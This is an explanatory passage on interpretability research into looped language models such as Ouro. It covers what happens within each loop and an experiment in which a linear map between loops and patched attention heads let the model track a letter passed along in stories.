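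Each loop of these models does much more than a single gradient step. Blayney and colleagues found that in most of them, one pass through the block goes through stages similar to those of a whole standard model, or of its middle layers. In Ouro, the early layers of later loops undo part of the previous loop's preparation for the output, so the readout is less accurate in the middle of a loop than at its start or end.

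*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* also tests Ouro after light fine-tuning on stories in which people pass a letter along. With a linear map trained to change the state between loops, the model correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers, compared with none without the map. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the runs with the map was enough for 248 correct answers. The researchers could trace the computation in this detail because they had designed the stories and knew who held the letter after each transfer. Ordinary text has no such record of correct intermediate answers.
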